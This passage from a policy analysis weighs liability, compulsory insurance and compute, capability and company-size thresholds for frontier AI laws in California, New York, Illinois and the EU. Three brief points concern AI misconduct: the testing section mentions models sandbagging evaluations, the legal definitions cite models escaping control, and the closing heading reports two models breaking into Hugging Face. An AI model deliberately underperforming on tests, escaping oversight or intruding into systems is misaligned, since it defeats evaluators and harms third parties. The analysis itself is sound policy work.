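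Weil could cite *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993) as support for punishing near misses. The Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a $19,000 loss, and several justices reasoned that the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage if it had succeeded. But the potential harm in that case was mostly to the plaintiff, while nearly all the victims of an AI catastrophe would be people outside the lawsuit. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring such people.

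Courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so a careful developer would not owe them. A state legislature could change that rule, but it could not override the Supreme Court's limit.

The scheme runs into the judgment-proof problem again when the risks are very large. Weil discusses a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. If each of eight billion lives is valued at $10 million, the expected harm is $80 billion. If the chance of a near miss were again 10 percent, the award would have to be $800 billion. If the first accident is the catastrophe itself, there will have been no earlier near miss to punish.

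### Compulsory insurance

Insurers could charge developers for catastrophic risk every year, without waiting for a near miss. Whether this would also make developers safer depends on how well insurers can observe the precautions developers take, as Shavell showed in his 2005 article.

Suppose the developer in Ramakrishnan's example had to insure against the full $200 billion, and the insurer could check its safety measures and charged a fair price. If each risk is treated as annual, the yearly premium would be $2 billion with the basic program, $1 billion with the advanced one and $200 million with the comprehensive one. The developer would choose the comprehensive program, which would save it $1.8 billion a year in premiums compared with the basic one.

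If the insurer couldn't tell the safety programs apart, it would have to charge the same premium for all of them. The developer would then gain nothing by spending money on safety, so it would choose no program. The insurer would expect this and charge for a 2 percent risk, or $4 billion a year. Compulsory insurance would have doubled the risk, because an uninsured developer would at least have its own $5 billion to lose. The high premium might still do some good by discouraging the developer from building the model.

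Insurance also affects the choice between negligence and strict liability. Ramakrishnan's case for negligence assumes that the developer is uninsured. If a well-informed insurer fully covered the developer, the developer would take the right precautions under strict liability too, and would also pay for the remaining risk.

Trout (2026) argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that insurers can learn enough about AI to do this job. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps insurers price and cover AI risks. He completed the research before joining, but his employer would benefit if lawmakers followed his advice.

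Trout points out that insurers have often made new technologies safer. They paid for electrical equipment standards and car crash ratings. After American states made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Better machinery and rising wages could also explain some of that fall. He argues that insurers can now test AI systems by attacking them in controlled conditions, which is much cheaper than testing a nuclear plant to destruction.

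Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, are skeptical because of the history of cyberattack insurance. For years, most companies did not have to report attacks, so insurers had little data. Hackers also kept changing their methods. A wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

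Insurers also struggled to judge how secure their customers were. Most relied on long questionnaires that missed important technical details. Many avoided closer inspection because they feared losing business to less demanding rivals. They usually based premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so better security earned little or no discount. After an attack, lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes kept investigators' findings out of the record so that plaintiffs couldn't use them, which reduced the customer's liability but didn't make its computers safer.

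Trout accepts much of this history but thinks the market has improved. Some insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously, and most agree on a few basic requirements, such as a second proof of identity at login. He also argues that pricing by company size or scale of deployment is better than nothing, because companies then pay more as they do more. That is reasonable, but a premium based on size would not rise if a developer greatly increased the danger by removing a safeguard.

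The two sides agree that insurers need better information and that developers should have to report incidents. They disagree mainly about whether insurers would use the information to prevent accidents or only to defend lawsuits. For ordinary liability cover, experience with cyber insurance supports Schwarcz and Wolff's doubts about prevention. Trout's stronger argument is about catastrophes, where a single payout could ruin an insurer, which gives it much more reason to inspect.

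Insurers may refuse to cover catastrophes. Trout reports that by January 2026, some major insurers had begun to exclude AI from their policies, and OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy as much cover as they wanted. After the attacks of September 11, 2001 cost them $32.5 billion, insurers likewise cut back sharply on terrorism cover or stopped selling it, and the government had to step in to keep construction and air travel going.

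Insurers can't spread the risk across their customers if a flaw in one widely used model harms thousands of them at once. A law that required every frontier developer to carry $200 billion of cover might therefore work as a ban, because no insurer would sell it.

Insurance exclusions can make the businesses that use AI more cautious. A hospital whose insurer won't cover AI failures has to bear the losses itself, so it may test a model more thoroughly or demand better terms from the developer. That doesn't help people outside the contract, who would bear most of the losses in a catastrophe.

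### What nuclear power did about the same problem

Congress faced a similar refusal in the 1950s. Companies did not want to build nuclear plants if one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would pool only $60 million of cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators of large reactors to buy that cover, added $500 million of government money and capped liability at the combined $560 million.

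Congress later replaced the government's contribution with one from the industry. Each site must now carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of every large reactor in the country must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor. This creates a fund of about $16 billion and gives every owner a reason to care about the safety of the others' plants. Liability is capped there, although Congress has promised to consider further help for victims.

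Trout regards nuclear insurance as a success. In the 1970s, he says, insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in every 400 years of running a reactor, and they were roughly right. A government report from that time estimated once in every 20,000 years. Serious incidents have since fallen more than tenfold, and he credits part of that drop to insurers' inspections and safety ratings.

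It is hard to say how much credit the insurers deserve, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also licenses and inspects every plant, and it tightened its rules after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The insurers have always worked alongside a powerful regulator, so their record can't show that they could replace one.

The fund is also small compared with the cost of the worst accidents. In 2016, Japan's government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at 21.5 trillion yen, then nearly $190 billion. An American accident on that scale would use up the $16 billion and leave more than 90 percent of the cost to victims and taxpayers. Price-Anderson made nuclear insurance possible partly by capping the industry's liability, and that cap brings back the judgment-proof problem in another form.

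*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes compulsory insurance for AI that would cover only catastrophes and apply only to a few major developers. Ideally, these developers would own the insurer together, as a mutual. A developer could not meet the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary, as some large technology companies do for other risks. The mutual could inspect all its members and pay for safety research that no single company would fund.

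Such a scheme would have far fewer members than the nuclear fund, which can call on more than ninety reactors. If six developers each promised to pay $10 billion after an accident, the total would be $60 billion, less than a third of the loss in Ramakrishnan's example. One of the six might already be bankrupt, and the others might have to withdraw their own models because of the same flaw, losing the revenue they needed to pay. The members are also rivals, and each would have to show its most valuable secrets to an insurer partly owned by its competitors.

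## Where to draw the line: compute, capability or company size

Every size-tiered law, including compulsory insurance for "a few major developers," needs a rule for deciding who counts as major. Bommasani and colleagues define such a rule as one that compares a measured quantity with a fixed value and puts heavier duties on whoever is above it. American law has many of these rules. For example, businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from some federal record-keeping duties, and banks with at least $250 billion in assets get extra scrutiny from the Federal Reserve. For AI, the main candidates for the measured quantity are compute, capability and company size.

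### Counting operations

A compute trigger covers a model if its training took more than a stated number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". President Biden's executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold at 10^26, and California and other US states now use the same figure. The EU also has a much lower threshold for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. It is 10^23 for models that can generate language, images or video, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

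A developer can estimate the number before training starts:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

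6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

which is well above the EU's threshold but only about a third of the American one. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is almost exactly this size, and Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, puts its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25. To reach 10^26, the model in the example would have to train on about 42 trillion tokens.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week does about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in a little over five weeks and the American threshold of 10^26 in a year. Renting newer chips to reach them would cost about $7 million and $70 million respectively, on what Heim and Koessler admit are optimistic assumptions about price. If they are right, the $100 million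 cost condition in SB 1047 would have been harder to meet than its compute threshold, because $100 million would have bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk" because three loose links connect the two. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to make it more capable, and greater capability tends to make it riskier.

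The case for a compute threshold is practical. A developer knows before training how much compute it will use, so a rule can require it to protect the model from theft during training. The calculation costs almost nothing, and a cloud provider can check it without learning how the model works. Because large training runs are expensive, a high threshold also spares academics and most start-ups. A developer that uses less compute with the same methods will generally get a weaker model.

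Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute only as a first filter. Developers whose models exceed a compute threshold would have to notify a regulator, test their models and assess the risks. The results would determine which safeguards a model needs, and a developer could drop early precautions that turned out to be unnecessary. The EU's system is broadly similar. A developer whose model exceeds 10^25 operations of training compute can try to show that it poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing one.

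A crude measure matters less when the duty it triggers is light. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that requiring developers to register large models with the government has little downside, even if the rule covers some harmless ones. It also argues that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until agencies can evaluate models well themselves. This defense doesn't extend to an expensive duty or a ban on release, where covering a harmless model by mistake could cost its developer millions of dollars.

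Heim and Koessler add that tort law should not depend on compute thresholds. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests, however, that judges and regulators might treat compute as a sign of risk under existing law. In a negligence case, for instance, a very large training run might help show that the developer should have expected dangerous abilities.

### What the count leaves out

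Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed threshold to work. For example, the language model Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with less than 5 percent as many parameters. On one public leaderboard, the best daily scores of small models rose from about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. A compute count also doesn't reflect safety work, so two models can have the same count even if only one has had safety training. Hooker found no policy that explained why its threshold was set at 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

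Much of a model's ability now comes from work done after the main training run, such as teaching it to reason at length before answering or connecting it to a search tool. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such changes can improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute. A model trained with 10^25 operations might then perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, which is half to twice the American threshold.

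OpenAI demonstrated this in September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, when it announced o1, a model trained to reason before it answers. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, the smaller o1-mini could outperform many frontier models in math and coding but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Epoch AI thinks it was probably below even the EU's lower threshold. A model can also be trained at a larger scale without becoming much more capable. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but that testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

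Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken only gradually. They also advised regulators to count only the main training run, because later stages usually added about 1 percent more compute. That advice has become harder to defend, because by mid-2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan were reporting industry estimates of 10 to 20 percent, and many observers expected the share to grow. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the EU's law also mentions the compute used to generate synthetic training data.

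Even a longer list would leave some cases unclear. Suppose a developer plans a run of 9 × 10^25 operations, but it fails partway and the developer has to repeat a fifth of the work. If the repeated work counts, the total is 1.08 × 10^26, which puts the model over the American threshold even though the extra computation didn't make it any better. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask how to treat a model that keeps learning after release, or one whose efficient design was discovered by another model that is above the threshold. States could answer these questions differently, so the law might cover a model in one state but not in another.

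Thresholds for particular fields have their own problems. Biden's order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data. Hooker points out that a developer could avoid it by keeping biological data below half of the total. One model had already exceeded the threshold sixfold, though it wasn't clearly more dangerous than its predecessors.

She would replace fixed numbers with a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a set percentage of each year's models, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index. This would keep the rule up to date, but a percentage covers the same share of models whether all of them are harmless or all of them are dangerous. It picks out the leading models, which is useful only if the danger is concentrated among them.

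Heim and Koessler describe a tradeoff in updating a fixed compute threshold. Better training methods let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But lowering it would bring more small developers under the rules and make oversight more expensive.

### How many models are above each threshold

Epoch AI's list, which runs to about the middle of 2025, contains 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold. Twelve developers made them, with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic accounting for 19. Epoch AI estimated that only two were above 10^26 FLOP: Grok-3 and, with much less certainty, Claude Opus 4. It could not rule out that another 22 models were above the EU's threshold.

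When a developer publishes too little about a model, Epoch AI often has to estimate its compute from test scores. For models whose compute was known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Compute may therefore be easy for a developer to calculate but hard for outsiders to check without records from the developer or its cloud provider. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier AI rules in New York to warn against letting companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them, because many may do nothing.

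The number of models above compute thresholds is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast about 30 notable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) has a median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 165 (range 103 to 306) above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

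The EU has been slow to respond. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. Amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026 did not suspend or delay the duties on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

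The number of companies to supervise can grow more slowly than the number of models. The twelve developers on Epoch AI's list averaged nearly three models each, and a regulator that already inspects a company's security doesn't have to start again for every new model.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

A capability trigger covers any model that can do something the law specifies, such as exploit unknown software flaws above a set success rate. Bommasani and colleagues compare it to the federal limit on lead in children's products, which depends on laboratory tests of the product, not on what it cost to make. A capability trigger could cover a small but dangerous model and leave out a large harmless one.

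*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that capability can help decide when a model needs more safeguards, whereas compute should only identify models for a closer look. Some companies already use capability this way. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, links particular abilities to particular safety measures. The EU's law does this more loosely, using a compute threshold as a proxy for "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models.

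Measuring a model's abilities is much harder than counting the operations used to train it. Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change a model's score. A test can prove that a model can do something but not that it can't, because a different tester might find a way. Developers can choose favorable tests, and a model may deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The results also come too late for some purposes. If developers have to guard a model only after a test shows that it is dangerous, someone may already have stolen it.

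A capability trigger can also punish a company for testing. Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 40 percent chance of revealing an ability that would bring $50 million of new duties. Running the test then costs the developer

$1 million + 0.4 × $50 million = $21 million

on average, and not running it costs nothing. Ball and Ramakrishnan regard this as a serious flaw. Liability can discourage research in the same way, as it did at DuPont.

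A legislature can remove most of this incentive by requiring the tests regardless of what the developer expects to find, but it then needs a compute or company-size threshold to decide who has to test.

### Counting the company's money

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text for a company trigger defines a "covered frontier developer" as one that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only spending on broadly capable models counts, meaning those intended to handle a wide range of intellectual tasks and to reason at least about as well as a typical person. They offer the $1 billion figure as an illustration. A legislature could choose another amount, count only spending on computing, or also require the developer to have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP.

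They argue that many of the dangers don't come from any single model. A foreign government could steal a valuable algorithm, or an employee could sabotage the company's safety systems. A developer might also have one model that is a skilled autonomous agent but knows little about biological weapons, and a weaker model that knows a lot about them. Using the two together could be riskier than using either alone.

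A company trigger also avoids arguments over when an updated model becomes a new one, because the law can require reports at regular intervals. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking, where a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Regulating each drug separately makes sense, by contrast, because a pill does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

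Today's leading developers are far above the $1 billion threshold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate, it would pass the threshold in about nine days, although some of the money went to serving customers and would not count as research. But in 2023 it spent only $433 million on computing, so it might well have been below the threshold when it was already a leading developer.

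A company threshold set at a fixed dollar amount could go out of date about as quickly as a model threshold set at a fixed number of operations. Anthropic's computing budget has been growing about fourfold a year, enough to take a company from $250 million to $1 billion in a year. This weakens Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument that a company threshold would need updating much less often than a model threshold, although they are right that the leading companies change more slowly than their models.

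Three weeks before Ball and Ramakrishnan published their proposal, Bommasani and colleagues had advised against thresholds based on generic company measures, such as total revenue or number of employees. They pointed out that a small company can build an influential and potentially risky model, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek had done. Even OpenAI and Anthropic could look small by number of employees. Such thresholds could also cover a large company in another industry that was only experimenting with AI.

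The two proposals are closer than they look, because Ball and Ramakrishnan count only spending on AI research. That deals with the industrial giant and with developers that have few employees, but not with the cheap, dangerous model that Bommasani and colleagues fear. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their trigger might not be enough if dangerous abilities spread well beyond the leading companies, and say they have no very good answer.

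California's SB 53 combines a model threshold with a company one. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and places heavier duties on those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Revenue is easier to verify than research spending, but a laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no product yet on the market would escape the heavier duties. A threshold based on research spending would cover it once it had spent enough of that money.

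Legislatures could also count users. The EU's Digital Services Act singles out online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the AI Act lets regulators consider whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. The number of users is a reasonable measure of how much society depends on a model. But nobody knows that number before release, and the developer of a freely downloadable model may never know it.

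### Four awkward cases

The table applies the three triggers to cases that a legislature should expect to meet.

| Case | More than 10^26 FLOP | Dangerous capability | More than $1 billion a year on AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small distilled model | Not covered | Covered if tests reveal the ability | Covered only if its developer spends enough |
| Efficient newcomer | Not covered | Covered if tests reveal the ability | Probably not covered |
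| Large model used only in-house | Covered if the law applies to training as well as sales | Covered only if the developer tests it or lets others do so | Covered if the developer spends enough |
| Conglomerate's AI subsidiary | Covered only if it trains a very large model | Covered if tests reveal the ability | Depends on AI spending, and on whether the law adds up the whole group's |

In distillation, a large "teacher" model produces material for training a smaller "student". For example, training a student with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^24 operations, about an eighth of the EU's threshold. If a teacher with a trillion parameters generated half of those tokens, at about two operations per parameter for each token, that took another 10^25 operations. Counting the teacher's operations would put the student just over the threshold.

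Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that European regulators could also classify a distilled model, one trained on a larger model's answers, by its abilities. A rule based on company size works well if OpenAI or Google makes the distilled model, but badly if a small company does, perhaps by collecting answers from someone else's model. Fine-tuning raises the same problem, since it typically takes less than 1 percent of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A small team could download a powerful model and add a dangerous skill for very little money.

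**Efficient newcomer.** By DeepSeek's own figures, its V3 model of December 2024 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at less than $6 million. That excludes staff, earlier experiments and chip purchases, so its total research budget was much larger, but probably still below $1 billion. Hooker adds that compute rules are unclear about how to count models that, like V3, use only some of their parameters at a time.

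**In-house model.** Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that keeps a powerful model to itself and uses it to trade on the financial markets. SB 53's compute threshold applies once training begins, so it covers a large model that never goes on sale. The EU's law applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* shows, so a purely internal model may fall outside it. A capability trigger is weak here because outsiders can't test a model they have no access to, and this is the case where a company trigger works best.

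**Conglomerate's subsidiary.** Epoch AI lists a model called Metabrain from the Saudi oil company Aramco. It estimates the model's training compute at 1.1 × 10^25 operations, just above the EU's threshold, but rates the estimate as imprecise. A threshold based on revenue alone would cover Aramco even if its model were tiny. SB 53 would not cover Aramco for Metabrain, which is well below the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. But if Aramco trained a model above that threshold, SB 53's revenue test would count the whole group's revenue, so even a subsidiary with few sales of its own would have the heavier duties.

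No trigger deals well with all four cases. Compute and AI spending are better for deciding who has to test, and test results are better for deciding which safeguards a model needs. The distilled model and the newcomer's model can still escape testing if their developers are small, so an agency needs the power to order tests of such models when it has a specific reason for concern. The EU has gone some way towards this by setting up a scientific panel that can alert regulators to a risky model below the threshold.

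### Staying just below the threshold

Size thresholds in other industries have changed how companies behave. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied French firms between 1995 and 2007. Many French labor rules began at 50 employees, including duties to set up a works council and to prepare a formal plan before large layoffs. An unusually large number of firms stopped growing just short of 50 employees.

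"Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution: Evidence from France" estimates that French labor rules that start at 50 employees affected firms above the threshold as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labor would. The whole economy lost 3.4 percent of GDP, but would have lost 1.3 percent if wages had been able to fall freely. The loss was larger partly because rigid wages turned the extra cost into unemployment. That hardly applies to AI developers, so the 3.4 percent figure is a poor guide to what an AI threshold would cost. The clustering of firms just below 50 employees is more relevant to AI rules.

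*Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations* (Sneeringer and Key, 2011) found signs that some American livestock farms similarly kept their herds below size limits to avoid stricter regulation. Under federal water pollution rules, a farm counts as large if it has, for example, 2,500 hogs weighing at least 55 pounds or 700 mature dairy cows.

A developer has more reason to shrink a training run to avoid the rules when the run is only slightly above the compute threshold. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, a developer planning to use 1.1 × 10^26 could avoid the rules by cutting the run by a tenth. Frontier training compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so the cut would set the developer back by only about four weeks. A developer planning to use 5 × 10^26 would have to give up fourteen months of growth, and would probably rather obey the law than fall so far behind its rivals.

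Avoidance is also more worrying in AI than in French labor law. A firm that stops at 49 employees stays small, but a developer that keeps training compute below 10^26 operations can make up the difference with distillation or by letting the model reason for longer. It could end up with a model as capable as the one it had planned, while having fewer legal duties.

Companies might avoid a spending threshold by dividing their research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labor law already have ways to treat linked companies as one, and that regulators would easily notice this among so few developers. Their reply is convincing for subsidiaries, but a developer that pays an independent laboratory for finished models would be harder to deal with, since the price may not look like research spending.

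### Do tiers help small companies or protect large ones?

Supporters of tiers argue that exemptions keep the market open. Ball and Ramakrishnan say a high spending threshold would spare start-ups and reduce the pressure towards a market with only a few large firms. The French study partly supports this, because small firms benefited when their larger competitors bore the cost of the rules. But the firms that benefited were not necessarily more productive or innovative, and some had deliberately stopped growing.

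Critics worry that tiers protect the leading companies from their most likely challengers. Suppose the duties that apply above $500 million in revenue cost $20 million a year. A developer that earns $17 billion a quarter would barely notice. A challenger with $490 million in revenue and a 30 percent profit margin would need about $67 million in extra sales to cover the cost, so growing just past the threshold would reduce its profit.

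This matters less the faster the challenger is growing. It needs 14 percent more revenue to break even, which could take a mature manufacturer several years. An AI company that triples its sales every year would reach that level in about six weeks. The threshold is unlikely to hold back a fast-growing rival for long, but it could discourage a company with a steady business in one specialized field.

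Fixed compute thresholds gradually reach smaller companies. The computing power a dollar buys for AI has been doubling about every two years, according to figures cited by Heim and Koessler. At that rate, a training run that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost about $7 million in 2031. A rule written for a few very large companies would by then cover companies with a tenth of their training budgets. SB 53's revenue condition would exempt many of them from its heavier duties, but the EU's 10^25 threshold has no such condition.

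At the top of the market, neither effect is likely to be large compared with the cost of chips. Epoch AI's median forecast is that the hardware for the largest training run in 2030 will cost about $200 billion. Compliance at $20 million a year would be one ten-thousandth of that, so exempting a start-up would do almost nothing to help it compete at the frontier. Tiers matter more to companies that sell cheaper or specialized models, and a fixed compute threshold will reach those companies next.

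Approval delays could do more than paperwork to protect leading companies from competition. If a law made every developer above the threshold wait three months for approval, an established company could keep selling its previous model while it waited, but a challenger with its first product would have to pay its staff and computing bills with nothing to sell.

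## What the size-tiered laws require and how they are enforced

The main size-tiered laws, in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union, require the largest developers to disclose information about their safety work and report accidents. The EU also requires them to reduce certain risks. None of these laws makes a developer wait for approval before it releases a model.

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the vetoed bill as a stricter version of the new law. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The state amended the act in March 2026, before it took effect, and the new text copies most of California's definitions. The final version dropped outside audits and whistleblower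 protections and lowered the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois became the third state to enact such a law in July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315.

Much of the EU's AI Act regulates particular uses of AI, but one part covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The table compares that part with the three state laws as of December 2026. "Large" developers are those with annual revenue above $500 million, the threshold in the state laws.

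| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act (systemic-risk models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training compute above 10^26 operations; heavier duties for large developers | Same as California | Same as California | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish one and follow it | Same as California | Same, from January 2028 | Developers document their tests and risks for the regulator |
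| Incident reports | Within 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York | Serious incidents, without undue delay |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly for large developers, from January 2028 | None on a fixed schedule, but the Commission can evaluate models |
| Duty to reduce risk | Only as the developer's own framework promises | Same as California | Same as California | Assess and mitigate systemic risks; adequate cybersecurity |
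| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General and an office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Highest main penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher |
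| Private lawsuits | Only by employees, over whistleblowing | None under the act | None under the act | No damages claim in the act; other law may provide one |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2, 2026 |

In 2026, the EU postponed its main rules for high-risk AI systems, but this did not affect the rules in the table, as the National Law Review confirms. Models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*.

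### Duties to disclose

SB 53, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires every developer above the compute threshold to publish a short report when it releases a new model. The report covers basic facts such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer's report must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

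All three states define "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition therefore excludes a chatbot that harms teenagers in separate incidents, no matter how many it harms.

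Developers may black out parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain why and keep the full text for five years. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though a statement made reasonably and in good faith is not a violation.

New York and Illinois also require large developers to register. Under New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a statement naming its owners and a contact for officials. New York requires the statement to be renewed every two years, and Illinois requires renewal every year.

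A federal reporting rule could eventually replace some of these duties. California and New York would let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal rule if the state agency approved it. Illinois would accept a federal substitute only if it also required independent audits.

### Duties to keep one's own promises

The three state laws center on the safety framework, a document that each large developer has to write. It must explain, among other subjects, how the developer decides which model abilities are dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it responds to accidents. The developer must then do what the framework commits it to. The laws don't set a minimum standard for any of these subjects.

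Suppose developer A promises six weeks of testing for biological-weapons knowledge before each release, with two outside laboratories, but stops after four weeks. Developer B promises one week of testing by its own staff and completes it. Only A has violated SB 53, although B tested far less. In a negligence case, a court would measure both against reasonable care, and B would probably face a greater risk of liability than A.

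This gives developers a reason to promise little. The laws limit that incentive by requiring large developers to review their frameworks every year and to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. A large developer that loosened its definition of a dangerous model would therefore have to do so publicly. New York also requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how a developer handles each subject, which makes vague language harder to defend.

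The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires an outside audit. The auditor must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and its pay can't depend on the results. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit covers compliance, although Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it a safety audit. The auditor determines whether the developer published the required documents and followed its framework, and assesses its internal controls, so developer B could pass if it kept its promise of one week of testing.

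These requirements do not replace the duty of care in tort law. The California legislature wrote in SB 53 that it intended to create more transparency, and that safety would also depend on developers "taking due care". All three state laws add to the duties under other law and preserve existing rights to sue. How a court should treat a developer that followed its framework and still hurt someone is a separate question.

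### A duty to reduce risk

The EU goes further than the states. According to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), the developer of a systemic-risk model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks. It must also monitor and report serious incidents and keep the model adequately secure. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the relevant dangers, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. This list is broader than the states' definition of catastrophic risk.

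So developer B could not defend itself in Europe merely by showing that it had kept its promise, because the Commission could find that one week of testing was too little. In this respect the EU's duty resembles negligence, except that a regulator can enforce it before anyone is hurt.

The EU's AI Act shares negligence law's main uncertainty, because a developer cannot tell from words like "adequate" how much to spend. A voluntary code of practice is meant to give companies a clearer way to show compliance. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, while Meta has not. Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta must still obey the act, but it has to show its compliance another way.

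### Was the Hugging Face breach a reportable incident?

California's reporting rule was in force when two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, yet the rule may not have covered the breach. SB 53 recognizes four kinds of "critical safety incident":

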